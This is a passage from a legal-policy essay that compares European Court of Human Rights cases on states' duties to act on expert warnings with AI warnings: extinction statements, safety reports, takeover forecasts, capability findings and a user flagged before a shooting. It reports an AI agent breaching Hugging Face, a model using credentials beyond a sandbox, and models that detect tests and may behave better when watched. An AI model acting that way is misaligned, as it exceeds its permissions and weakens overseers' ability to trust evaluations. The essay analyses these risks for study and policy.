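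In March 1996 a parliamentary commission of inquiry reported that organised criminals controlled dumping sites there and that the authorities had known about illegal dumping since at least 1988. It cited a local health authority's finding that cancer death rates had doubled in thirty-five municipalities. In 1998 a second commission urged the authorities to investigate whether the waste was causing cancer. A study in *The Lancet Oncology* in September 2004 found that cancer mortality in one health district near Naples had been rising for decades, and called for urgent research into the link with waste. In 2011 the US Navy issued precautionary measures for its personnel in the area. The Court could find no systematic attempt by the Italian authorities to map the pollution before a decree of December 2013.

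Italy's main defence was that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness, but the Court did not require such proof. It first asked whether there was a "real and imminent" risk to life, its usual phrase in recent environmental cases for what *Osman* called a real and immediate risk. A real risk is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and an imminent risk is close in place and time. The pollution met this test because it had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable" for decades in towns that the authorities themselves had listed as affected.

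The judges then took what they described as a precautionary approach, holding that scientific uncertainty about the effects on a given person did not remove the duty. As in *Kurt v. Austria*, which they cited, one of the most important parts of the duty is to investigate how serious the risk is, because a state could otherwise escape the duty by doing no research. On the blog Strasbourg Observers, Heri (2025) describes the result as a risk-based approach to causality and highlights the judgment's due diligence obligations.

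The judgment does not mean that any suspicion obliges a state to act. The Court limited its reasoning to "the specific circumstances of the present case", in which the general risk had been known for a long time and the Court found that health studies had raised "credible prima facie concerns". The government did not appear to contest that the toxic substances, including carcinogens such as dioxins, posed a risk to life. The remaining uncertainty was about who would fall ill because of them. If scientists disagreed about whether a substance was harmful at all, a government would have a stronger defence for not acting, although it might still have to pay for research to settle the question.

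The Court held that these warnings first obliged Italy to find out which areas were polluted, with what, and how this affected people's health. It also expected Italy to act against the dumping and give residents timely information. It found delays and a lack of coordination in both the mapping and the clean-up. A 2019 regional report recorded that clean-up was complete at only 3 per cent of the sites in Campania that needed it, although the total included sites unrelated to the illegal dumping. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025), the seven judges found the violation of Article 2 unanimously. They gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy and set up an independent monitoring body and a public information platform.

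### The climate panel's reports

ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) links the Italian judgment's test for a risk to life with *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, which the Court decided in April 2024. In that case, an association of older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change.

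The Court held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland's climate policy violated Article 8, and unanimously that Switzerland had violated the right of access to a court under Article 6. It explained how Article 2, the right to life, could apply to climate change but did not decide whether it applied in this case. The judgment therefore supports an argument about the right to life only by analogy, even though the Court drew on Article 2 case law to work out what Article 8 required.

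The Court gave particular weight to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, citing the panel's thorough and transparent methods. Switzerland had not disputed the findings. The Court accepted that climate change seriously threatens human rights and that states are aware of this and able to act. Governments could hardly argue otherwise, since their own delegates approve the summaries of the panel's reports, which is true of very few scientific warnings.

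Judge Eicke, who dissented alone on Article 8, wrote that detailed engagement with scientific evidence "is not currently part of the Court's working practices". *The Use of Scientific Experts in Environmental Cases*, an article in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, quotes this passage and argues that the Court should turn to independent scientific experts more often. The criticism has some force, because judges who cannot assess the science themselves have to rely on the authority of whoever produced it. It applies less to the Italian case, where Parliament's own commissions had already assembled much of the evidence. Eicke also sat in that case and joined the unanimous finding.

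The Swiss case also showed how hard it is to complain about a danger to everybody. The Court rejected the four women's complaints because the women were not sufficiently affected as individuals, and let only the association continue. In the Italian case it refused to let associations complain, because it had made that exception only for climate change.

### What gave these warnings legal weight

| Case | Who warned | Whom the warning reached | Time before the harm | Article violated |
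|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Öneryıldız* | Experts chosen by a court | Four councils, the governor, the prime minister's Environment Office | Almost two years | 2 |
| *Budayeva* | A state institute and a district head | The republic's president, prime minister and disaster ministry | Between ten and a half months and eleven days | 2 |
| *Brincat* | Medical researchers | Anyone who read the journals | More than thirty years | 2 for the man who died, 8 for the others |
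| *Cannavacciuolo* | Parliamentary commissions, then epidemiologists | Parliament and the public | Pollution already under way | 2 |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | The IPCC | All governments and the public | Warming already under way | 8 (and 6, on access to a court) |

The Court has not listed what makes an expert warning count, but one feature these cases share is that the government could not easily dismiss the source. The Istanbul experts had a court's mandate, and the Mountain Institute existed to give such warnings. The Italian judgment suggests that an official source counts for more than a campaigning one. The Court mentioned that the environmental association Legambiente had reported the illegal burning of waste in 2003, but dated the Italian Parliament's knowledge from 2004, when a prosecutor and a parliamentary commission described the fires. However, the Court may have chosen that date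 only because it was the easiest to prove.

In these cases, specialists also understood the physical mechanism behind the danger. The Istanbul experts could assess the risk without guessing anyone's intentions, because they knew how methane forms and when it explodes. Turkish regulations already required gas drainage at rubbish tips. A government can check such a claim by sending an engineer to the site, but it is much harder to verify an informer's report about what a group of armed men is planning.

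The warnings also pointed to particular places or people. The experts in Istanbul were worried about houses fifty metres from the refuse, and the Maltese government employed the workers who were exposed. In the Italian case, the judges rejected the complaints of applicants who could not show that they or their relatives had lived in affected areas. The exposed group could still be very large. No police force could guard each of the 2.9 million people of the Terra dei Fuochi, but the authorities could protect them all by mapping the pollution and stopping the dumping.

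State control made it easier to find against the government, but it is not essential. In the Istanbul case the Court said the authorities had to act "especially" because they had set up the rubbish tip and authorised its operation. Malta owned the shipyard, and the authorities in Tyrnauz were responsible for the dam. In Campania, however, the dumping took place mostly on private land and outside any legal regulation. The Court noted that this set the case apart from most of its earlier ones on dangerous activities, but still found a duty to protect the residents.

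### How these cases differ from Beslan

The danger at Beslan was tied to a particular date, whereas a rubbish tip can explode on any day. The Court still considered the risk from the Istanbul tip immediate, because the risk could only grow while the tip kept operating in the same way.

A calculation with an invented figure shows why this makes sense. Suppose the tip had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding on any given day. No expert could have named the date, and an official might reasonably have expected no explosion in the next week. But 722 days passed between the report and the explosion, and the chance of no explosion in that time would have been 0.999 to the power of 722, or about 49 per cent. Even a small daily risk would therefore have made an explosion more likely than not.

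The remedies also differed in their running costs. Armed guards must be paid every day, but a gas-extraction system costs a council little once it is installed. An imprecise warning about a rubbish tip can therefore justify installing such a system, while an equally imprecise warning about terrorists could not justify posting guards.

In the Istanbul, Tyrnauz and Maltese cases, nobody was trying to kill anyone. Experts can watch a mountain slope openly for years without changing how it behaves, whereas terrorists hide their plans and can drive to another school if they find police at the first. The Campania case lies in between, because organised criminals caused much of the pollution and concealed it. But they were trying to get rid of waste cheaply, and the harm came from the poisons they left behind. Italy had to deal with criminals, as Russia did, but it did not need to predict when and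 where they would strike.

The authorities' failures also mostly differed from those in the Beslan case, which Russia lost because it did not organise its police against a particular attack. In the other cases the Court criticised missing or unenforced laws, weak supervision, neglected infrastructure and the failure to tell people what they were exposed to, which are largely breaches of the framework duty. In the Istanbul case the Court also found a breach of the preventive duty, because the authorities knew of a specific danger to specific houses. In the Tyrnauz case it referred to a missing legislative and administrative framework, although the warnings had specified the town, the season and the remedy.

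In the Istanbul judgment the Court stressed that people living near a dangerous activity have a right to information about the risk, and in the Maltese case it held that the state may have to inform them without being asked. But the Court also said that telling the residents of the Istanbul slum about the methane would not have been enough without practical measures, since most of them presumably had nowhere better to go.

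In all five cases the danger was physically present and measurable when experts warned of it. Methane was building up under the refuse, loose mud lay above a broken dam, men were breathing asbestos, dioxins had contaminated the soil and the climate was already warming. None of the five judgments concerns a warning about a kind of harm that had not yet begun anywhere.

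## What AI developers and scientific bodies have warned of

Most warnings about AI concern harm that has not yet happened anywhere, and they give governments very different information. A general warning is that AI could cause mass death. A forecast adds a date or a probability. A capability finding is a test result or formal judgment that a named AI model can do something dangerous, or that its developer cannot rule this out. A developer may also tell a government about a danger in confidence, or learn from a user's messages that the user may be planning violence.

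### General warnings

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prize-winning pioneers of modern AI. They declared that the world should give reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

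A minister who read this sentence learned that people building the technology thought it might kill everyone. It contained nothing about how, when or through whose system this might happen, and no proposal for a particular measure.

Governments launched a series of far more detailed scientific reports after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), appeared in February 2026. More than a hundred experts contributed, and over thirty countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It notes that some experts think this could end in human extinction, but judges that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

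The International AI Safety Report names three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. A government can check each year whether these conditions hold, whereas the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 2023 gave no conditions to check.

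The evidence in that edition dates from before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. In the summer of 2026 an AI agent, a system that acts on its own towards a goal, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agent came from an evaluation at OpenAI. According to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), it exploited flaws in how the platform processed data sets, reached internal data and credentials, and carried out thousands of actions across groups of servers. Hugging Face contained the breach.

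The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report in July, the panel (2026) warned that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and growing evidence that some already do. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told UN News (2026) that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

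In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that people would stay in control.

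The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the February report does. Its definition covers cases where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Under the February report's definition, people must also be practically unable to regain control, which does not fit a breach that Hugging Face contained. An official who compares the two documents without noticing this difference will think the danger has grown faster than it has.

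Unlike the UN's climate panel, whose summaries government delegates approve, the AI panel publishes findings that the UN does not review or approve. Its members declare broad agreement without endorsing every point. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, nevertheless described the realities in the preliminary report as "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside" in a UN press release. That description is too strong for the passages about future risks, because the panel says that evidence lags behind the technology.

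Both bodies call this lag an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may choose useless or harmful measures, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The UN panel adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, so they have to rely on what others tell them.

### Forecasts

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying he believed there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he called his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. He put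 the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed Christiano a week later and asked him to put a number on the risk. Christiano said that over the next year it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (systems much better than humans at almost everything) within a year at the current pace.

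Christiano's figures are consistent, because the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down, and in that case he put the yearly risk well above 10 per cent. A constant risk of 10 per cent a year adds up to about 27 per cent over three years (1 − 0.9³), while about 21 per cent a year would give roughly 50 per cent. He did not claim that the risk was constant, and he expected much of it to come after the first year.

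He heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, and he previously led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and at OpenAI. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. To support his forecast, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

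The probabilities are still one expert's judgment, and there is no record of earlier AI takeovers to check them against. They also depend on what governments do. Christiano hoped the real risk was below 50% because he hoped governments would slow the industry, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even then.

Such a forecast gives a government a time frame, a rough probability and an account of how the danger might arise. It does not identify which company or model might cause the harm, and everyone is a potential victim.

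Press coverage can change a forecast before it reaches officials. The subheading of Wells's article reads "AI will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than the statements he quotes. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still be improbable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition attached to the forecast, giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

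Hinton gave no such figure, but at the same event he warned more generally that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

### Capability findings

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. Twelve companies published or updated documents describing these arrangements in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Most of the arrangements were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

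In 2025 three companies reached a warning level for biological or chemical weapons:

- OpenAI classes a model as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It treated ChatGPT Agent and the GPT-5 model that reasons before answering as having reached this level. It called this a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence.
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, the first model to which it applied that level. Its tests had not definitively shown that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would.
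- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the company's first model to set off an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk, and the company added safeguards.

These companies announced only that their tests could no longer rule out that their models could help somebody build a weapon. A government therefore loses a reason for confidence, but does not learn how likely the danger is.

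The research behind these judgments is mixed. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In another, people using AI without the relevant safeguards did substantially better than people with only internet access on harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but many had few participants, and the models they tested were soon out of date. Some experts argue that novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and controlled materials and to carry out the laboratory work.

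Researchers cannot settle this by letting volunteers try to make a weapon. Even publishing a study on the subject may breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Much of the relevant data is classified, so some governments may know considerably more than the public reports contain.

The evidence on computer attacks is firmer, because a reported software flaw can be checked. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes tests from spring 2026 in which advanced models, working autonomously, found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending two malformed packets. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, although automated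 tools had run the faulty code five million times.

The panel also reports that security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The best score on a benchmark in which AI agents must reproduce 1,507 known flaws rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year. Developers restricted access to the models because the same skill is useful to both defenders and attackers. These findings give a government specific information about what a model can do and which kinds of software are exposed, but not about who might use it for an attack.

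Evidence of actual attacks was weaker when the *International AI Safety Report* appeared. The report found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger, and that it was hard to tell how much of the increase AI had caused. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI.

Developers also publish reassuring findings. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model as low. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that in tests using a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The figure for the older Mythos 5 was 39 per cent.

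But the new model wrote that it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December that a pre-release version had raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Anthropic's rating may well be right, but tests of this kind alone cannot establish that.

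### Confidential notice to a government

On 5 December 2026 the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which handles American codebreaking, had asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the statement announced no pause.

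The public knows that this warning exists but not what it contains. Officials may know exactly which encryption methods have a weakness and how serious it is. Secrecy is reasonable because publishing a weakness would help attackers, but it leaves the public unable to judge the companies' reassurance. A weakness can also matter before anyone can exploit it, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once someone has worked out a practical method.

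Governments also learn about models by testing them before public release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over national security concerns about their cyber capabilities.

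In these cases American officials acted because of what a model could do, without evidence that anyone was about to attack. The United States is not a party to the European Convention, but the United Kingdom is, and its institute had access to Mythos 5.2 before release.

### Information about one user's plans

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI said that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its abuse-detection systems flagged it in connection with violence. The company had considered telling the Canadian police but decided against it because it had not seen an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its threshold for contacting them.

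The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees had discussed the account, some of whom urged managers to alert the police. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Later in February it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and would have reported this account under the new criteria.

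Unlike the others, this type of warning can identify a person. A police officer could have visited the user, asked about guns and looked for earlier reports. From the public accounts, however, OpenAI does not seem to have known of a school or a date. Finnish police had seen the future gunman's videos before the Kauhajoki shooting, but no official had seen these messages because they had stayed inside the company.

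Looser criteria would produce more false alarms. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel. If, hypothetically, one user in a million wrote something each week that alarmed a reviewer, the companies would send the police a thousand reports a week. Most would probably concern people writing fiction, joking or in distress. The reports' usefulness would depend on how well the companies had sorted them.

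### What each type of warning contains

| Type | Source of harm | Method | Target | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | AI systems, or people using them | Broad categories, sometimes with the conditions for harm | Society or humanity | None |
| Forecast | Future AI systems | Takeover | Humanity | One to three years, with a probability |
| Capability finding | A named model, often in the hands of an unknown user | A particular ability, such as finding software flaws | Usually none, sometimes a type of software | None |
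| Confidential notice | Unknown attackers using a known weakness | An attack on encryption | Secret | "No immediate threat", according to the companies |
| One user's plans | An identifiable person | Gun violence, in the Tumbler Ridge case | None, as far as is known | None, as far as is known |

An official would learn much more from three warnings together than from any one of them: a general warning about biological weapons, a finding that a certain model might help a novice make them, and a report that a particular user has asked that model about a pathogen. But a scientific panel, a company's testing team and its abuse team produce these separately, and the warnings may not all reach the same government office.

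### How far scientists disagree

Experts disagree most about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* records that some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They differ over what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. More evidence about today's models can narrow these differences but will not remove them.

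*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, reviewed only experiments. Researchers scored the studies on whether they measured what they claimed to measure, whether they covered all of it, and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that the evidence gave loss of control "weak plausibility". They attributed this to immature tests and warned readers not to take it as a finding that the risk was low.

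*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction. Researchers have shown that current systems have some of the abilities that loss of control would require and use them in certain scenarios, but not that these systems can cause a full loss of control.

These assessments are compatible with Christiano's forecast, because the reviewers were grading experiments on existing systems and he was predicting what more capable ones will do. A government that accepted both would have weak direct evidence of a catastrophe, a serious expert who expects one soon, and an incident in which an agent broke into another company's systems, but no scientific consensus on how likely a catastrophe is.

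Scientists disagree much less about some other points. The software flaws are real, and both international bodies report that leading models can often recognise tests and that agents' ability to work alone has improved quickly. A minister who dismissed every AI warning because "experts disagree" would therefore be wrong about several of them. The main dispute about biological weapons is narrower, and concerns whether a lack of knowledge holds novices back or whether a lack of materials and practical skill still does.

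### Whether developers gain from alarm

Sceptics suspect that frontier AI developers warn about their own products because it is good for business. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Strict rules may also suit large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams that new competitors cannot. The UN panel urges caution about exaggerated claims for AI, though its example is companies that publicly blame layoffs on the technology.

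In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, and that policies based on such a definition will miss who is responsible. The 2023 sentence is open to the same objection, because it warned of "extinction from AI" without mentioning that some signatories ran the companies building it. The panel's September brief partly answers the objection. It attributed the Hugging Face breach to neglected cybersecurity and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, and companies control both their security and their training methods.

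There are good replies to the suspicion about profit. Many of those who warn have no product to sell, and some warnings go against the companies' interests. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, yet he wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft. Constantin reports that Christiano admitted this view was not widely held. A sceptic could answer that a pause by every company would protect the present leaders, but the pause would also deprive them of the advances they are spending enormous sums to achieve.

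Motives matter less when outsiders can check the claim. The flaw in OpenBSD exists whatever Anthropic or anyone else hoped to gain by publicising it, and the software's maintainers can test it themselves. Outsiders cannot check an estimated probability of extinction or a secret notice about encryption in the same way.

Companies also have reasons to play danger down. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers have incentives to withhold important information and that competition can push them to put speed before safety. A "low" risk rating makes a model easier to sell, and a company that reports its users to the police may lose customers who value privacy. A government that dismisses developers' warnings as marketing should be at least as wary of their reassurances.

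It can also consider whether a company took on any burden when it gave a warning. Signing the 2023 sentence committed nobody to anything, but releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards meant extra work for Anthropic and more refused requests for its customers. That makes the company's doubts about the model easier to believe.

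## Whether AI warnings amount to foreknowledge of the Beslan kind

The intelligence that Russia held by the end of August 2004 compares with the five types of AI warning as follows.

| | Beslan intelligence | General warning | Forecast | Capability finding | Confidential notice | One user's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Armed group in a known forest | AI systems, or anyone using them | Future AI systems | Named model, unknown user | Unknown attackers | Identifiable person |
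| Method | Hostage-taking | Broad categories | Takeover | A particular ability | Attack on a known weakness | Often a shooting |
| Target | Schools | Humanity | Humanity | Usually none | Secret | Often none |
| Place | A few districts | None | None | None | None | Perhaps the user's home town |
| Time | 1 September | None | One to three years | None | "No immediate threat" | Often none |
| Precedent | Three similar attacks in ten years | None | None | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Ordinary codebreaking | Many shootings |
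| Credibility | The ministry's own intelligence | Leading experts, disputed | Individual experts' judgment | Test results, some open to checking | Companies' unpublished research | A company's reading of messages |
| State control | Police, roads and schools | Laws on AI | Laws on AI | Laws on AI, sometimes access to the model | The state's own encryption | Police powers over the user |

None of the AI warnings matches the Beslan intelligence on every point. A report about one user comes closest, because it leads to a person and people have carried out such attacks before. A general warning has little in common with the Beslan intelligence except that it comes from a source officials have reason to take seriously.

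The Court has not ruled on any of these. Arnfinn Bårdsen, one of its judges, wrote in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) that none of its key judgments on digital technology concerns AI as such. He expects such cases only after states begin to apply their own AI rules, and expects the Court to build on its existing case law one case at a time.

A lawyer trying to prove that an AI warning had triggered the preventive duty would have to rely on cases about other dangers. The lawyer would need to show that the state had the warning, that the warning was credible, that the risk to life was real and immediate, and that the state had enough control to reduce it. The Court accepted all of these points against Russia in the Beslan case.

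### Whether the state has the warning

Governments have received the general warnings, since they commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and set up the UN's scientific panel themselves. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*). After the Maltese asbestos case, a state that employs people to follow AI research could hardly claim that nobody in its government had read these warnings.

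The objection is that the more specific a warning is, the less likely it is to have reached the government that would need to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI took their findings about encryption to the US government, whose knowledge does not count as Norway's or Portugal's. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over alleged failure to prevent mass shooting* (2026) reports that families of mass-shooting victims have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT flagged a potential threat and that the company did not alert the authorities. If they are right, the police had no warning to act on.

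An advocate of a duty to act can reply that the state should have required companies to report what they knew, but that argument belongs under the framework duty. The premise therefore holds for general warnings, forecasts and published findings, but often fails for the warnings that would help most.

### Whether the warning is credible

The North Ossetian ministry believed its own intelligence enough to put its staff on high alert. A government's conduct could similarly show that it believed a warning about AI. If a ministry delays the release of a model because its testers fear the model would help people make weapons, it cannot easily tell a court later that the fear was speculation.

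Holding governments to their own assessments gives them a reason not to make any. A state with no testing institute would have no assessments that could be used against it. The duty to investigate a serious risk, which the Court applied in the Italian waste case, partly solves this problem, but it applies only once there are credible concerns.

Whether a warning about AI amounts to foreknowledge of the Beslan kind depends on what it is about. A government can have a duty to act on a warning about a software flaw that engineers have reproduced, even if it reasonably doubts a warning about human extinction.

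### Whether the risk to life is real

In the Italian case the Court described a real risk as serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable. Sceptics can argue that loss of control is not ascertainable, because nobody is known to have died from it and the experiments support it only weakly. Misuse raises a different difficulty, because a model that could help make a pathogen harms nobody until someone who intends to make one uses it.

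In the Beslan case, the European Court of Human Rights wrote of a threat "of such magnitude, predictability and imminence". Russia faced all three, and nothing in the judgment suggests that enough magnitude can make up for a lack of predictability. Advocates of a duty to act on AI warnings usually point to the size of the possible disaster. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of a hundred deaths a year, more than enough reason to regulate a factory, but the Court does not calculate risk this way. A rule that did would be hard to limit, because anyone could bring a remote fear within it by imagining more victims.

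*Vyacheslavova and Others v. Ukraine* (2025) gives advocates better support. It concerned violent clashes in Odesa on 2 May 2014, during which a trade union building caught fire with protesters inside and forty-two people died. According to a commentary on the blog Strasbourg Observers, the authorities had intelligence about possible mass disorder, and the Court considered it "sufficient to confirm the existence of a real and immediate risk to life". The intelligence did not have to predict a fire, so officials can have foreknowledge without knowing exactly how people will die. This helps with warnings that describe an AI danger only in outline. However, riots are a familiar cause of death, and the police knew which city was at risk.

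### Whether the risk is immediate

The argument for a duty is weakest on immediacy. *Hasani v. Sweden* (March 2025) concerned the suicide of a man with a long-standing mental illness who had repeatedly shown signs of suicidal intent. A commentary on the Strasbourg Observers blog criticises the Court for looking only at the last days of his life and overlooking a persistent danger that the authorities knew about. If the Court gives so little weight to a documented danger to one person, it is unlikely to treat a three-year forecast of danger to everybody as immediate.

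The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about nuclear power in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). People living near a power station wanted a court to review the renewal of its licence, and the judges held that they had not shown a serious, specific and imminent danger to themselves. The case concerned access to a court, so it gives only indirect guidance on Article 2.

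An advocate will reply with the Istanbul rubbish tip, which the Court considered an immediate risk although the explosion came almost two years after the experts' report. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of AI takeover in the next year works out at about 1 in 3,500 a day, if spread evenly, and States regulate many smaller risks. But his figure is a judgment about systems that developers may soon build, whereas engineers could measure the methane already present in Istanbul.

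Immediacy could also depend on the time left to prevent the harm, so that a risk becomes immediate when the last good opportunity to act is close, even if the deaths are years away. This reading would suit someone who thinks a sufficiently capable AI system could not be switched off after release. The Court has not adopted this reading, and under it any irreversible danger would become immediate as soon as somebody argued convincingly that time was short.

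### Whether the state has enough control

The fighters who attacked Beslan trained on Russian territory, and Russian police controlled the roads they used. Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese, and Slovenia cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. Türk wants the countries where companies develop AI, and those that supply the industry, to agree on things that AI must never be allowed to do, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Most members of the Council of Europe have little of the leverage that comes from hosting or supplying AI companies.

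The *Osman* test requires only steps within a state's own powers, and in the Beslan case the Court required only steps that would "at least mitigate" the risk. Any state can set conditions for selling an AI system to its citizens and improve its defences against disease. Some can do much more. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a handbook chapter on AI, repeats a remark from a 2008 judgment on DNA databases that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility" for striking the right balance. That applies more naturally to the United Kingdom, which tests frontier models before release, than to Moldova.

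Victims would find it difficult to bring a claim against another state, even if it had greater control over the AI system. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), young people living in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of many European countries, and the Court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them. Someone in Lisbon harmed by a British AI system would probably face the same obstacle in a complaint against the United Kingdom.

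### A few companies and a named model

Advocates have a good answer to the objection that AI warnings identify no victims. They can argue that a warning can be vague about whom the state should protect if it is precise about where the danger will come from, and vice versa.

The Beslan judgment supports this to some extent, because the Court also criticised Russia for not acting against the group in the Malgobek forest. The Italian and Greek cases about released prisoners support it more clearly, because the prisoner was the only person the state could have identified.

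Frontier AI also comes from only a few companies. If, to use invented figures, ten companies together released thirty new models a year, a regulator with three hundred inspectors could assign ten to each model. The Court expected Russia to cover every educational facility in several districts at a few days' notice, so it could hardly call inspecting thirty models a year an impossible burden.

However, the model may not be the source of the harm. When the danger is misuse, the killer would be an unknown person among millions of users, and knowing which model that person will consult is a little like knowing which company made the lorry that brought the fighters to Beslan. A state that knows the model can make an attack harder, but it still does not know that one is coming.

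The argument is stronger for loss of control, where the system itself would do the harm. A named model in a known company's data centre resembles an armed group in a known forest, except that the Russian authorities had evidence of what the group intended. For the duty to arise, even a precisely identified source must be dangerous at the time. Italy won *Mastromatteo*, the leading case on released prisoners, because nothing had alerted the authorities that releasing the prisoners would put lives at real and immediate risk. An AI developer's tests would have to show that a particular model could escape control and was inclined to, and the published evidence falls well short of that.

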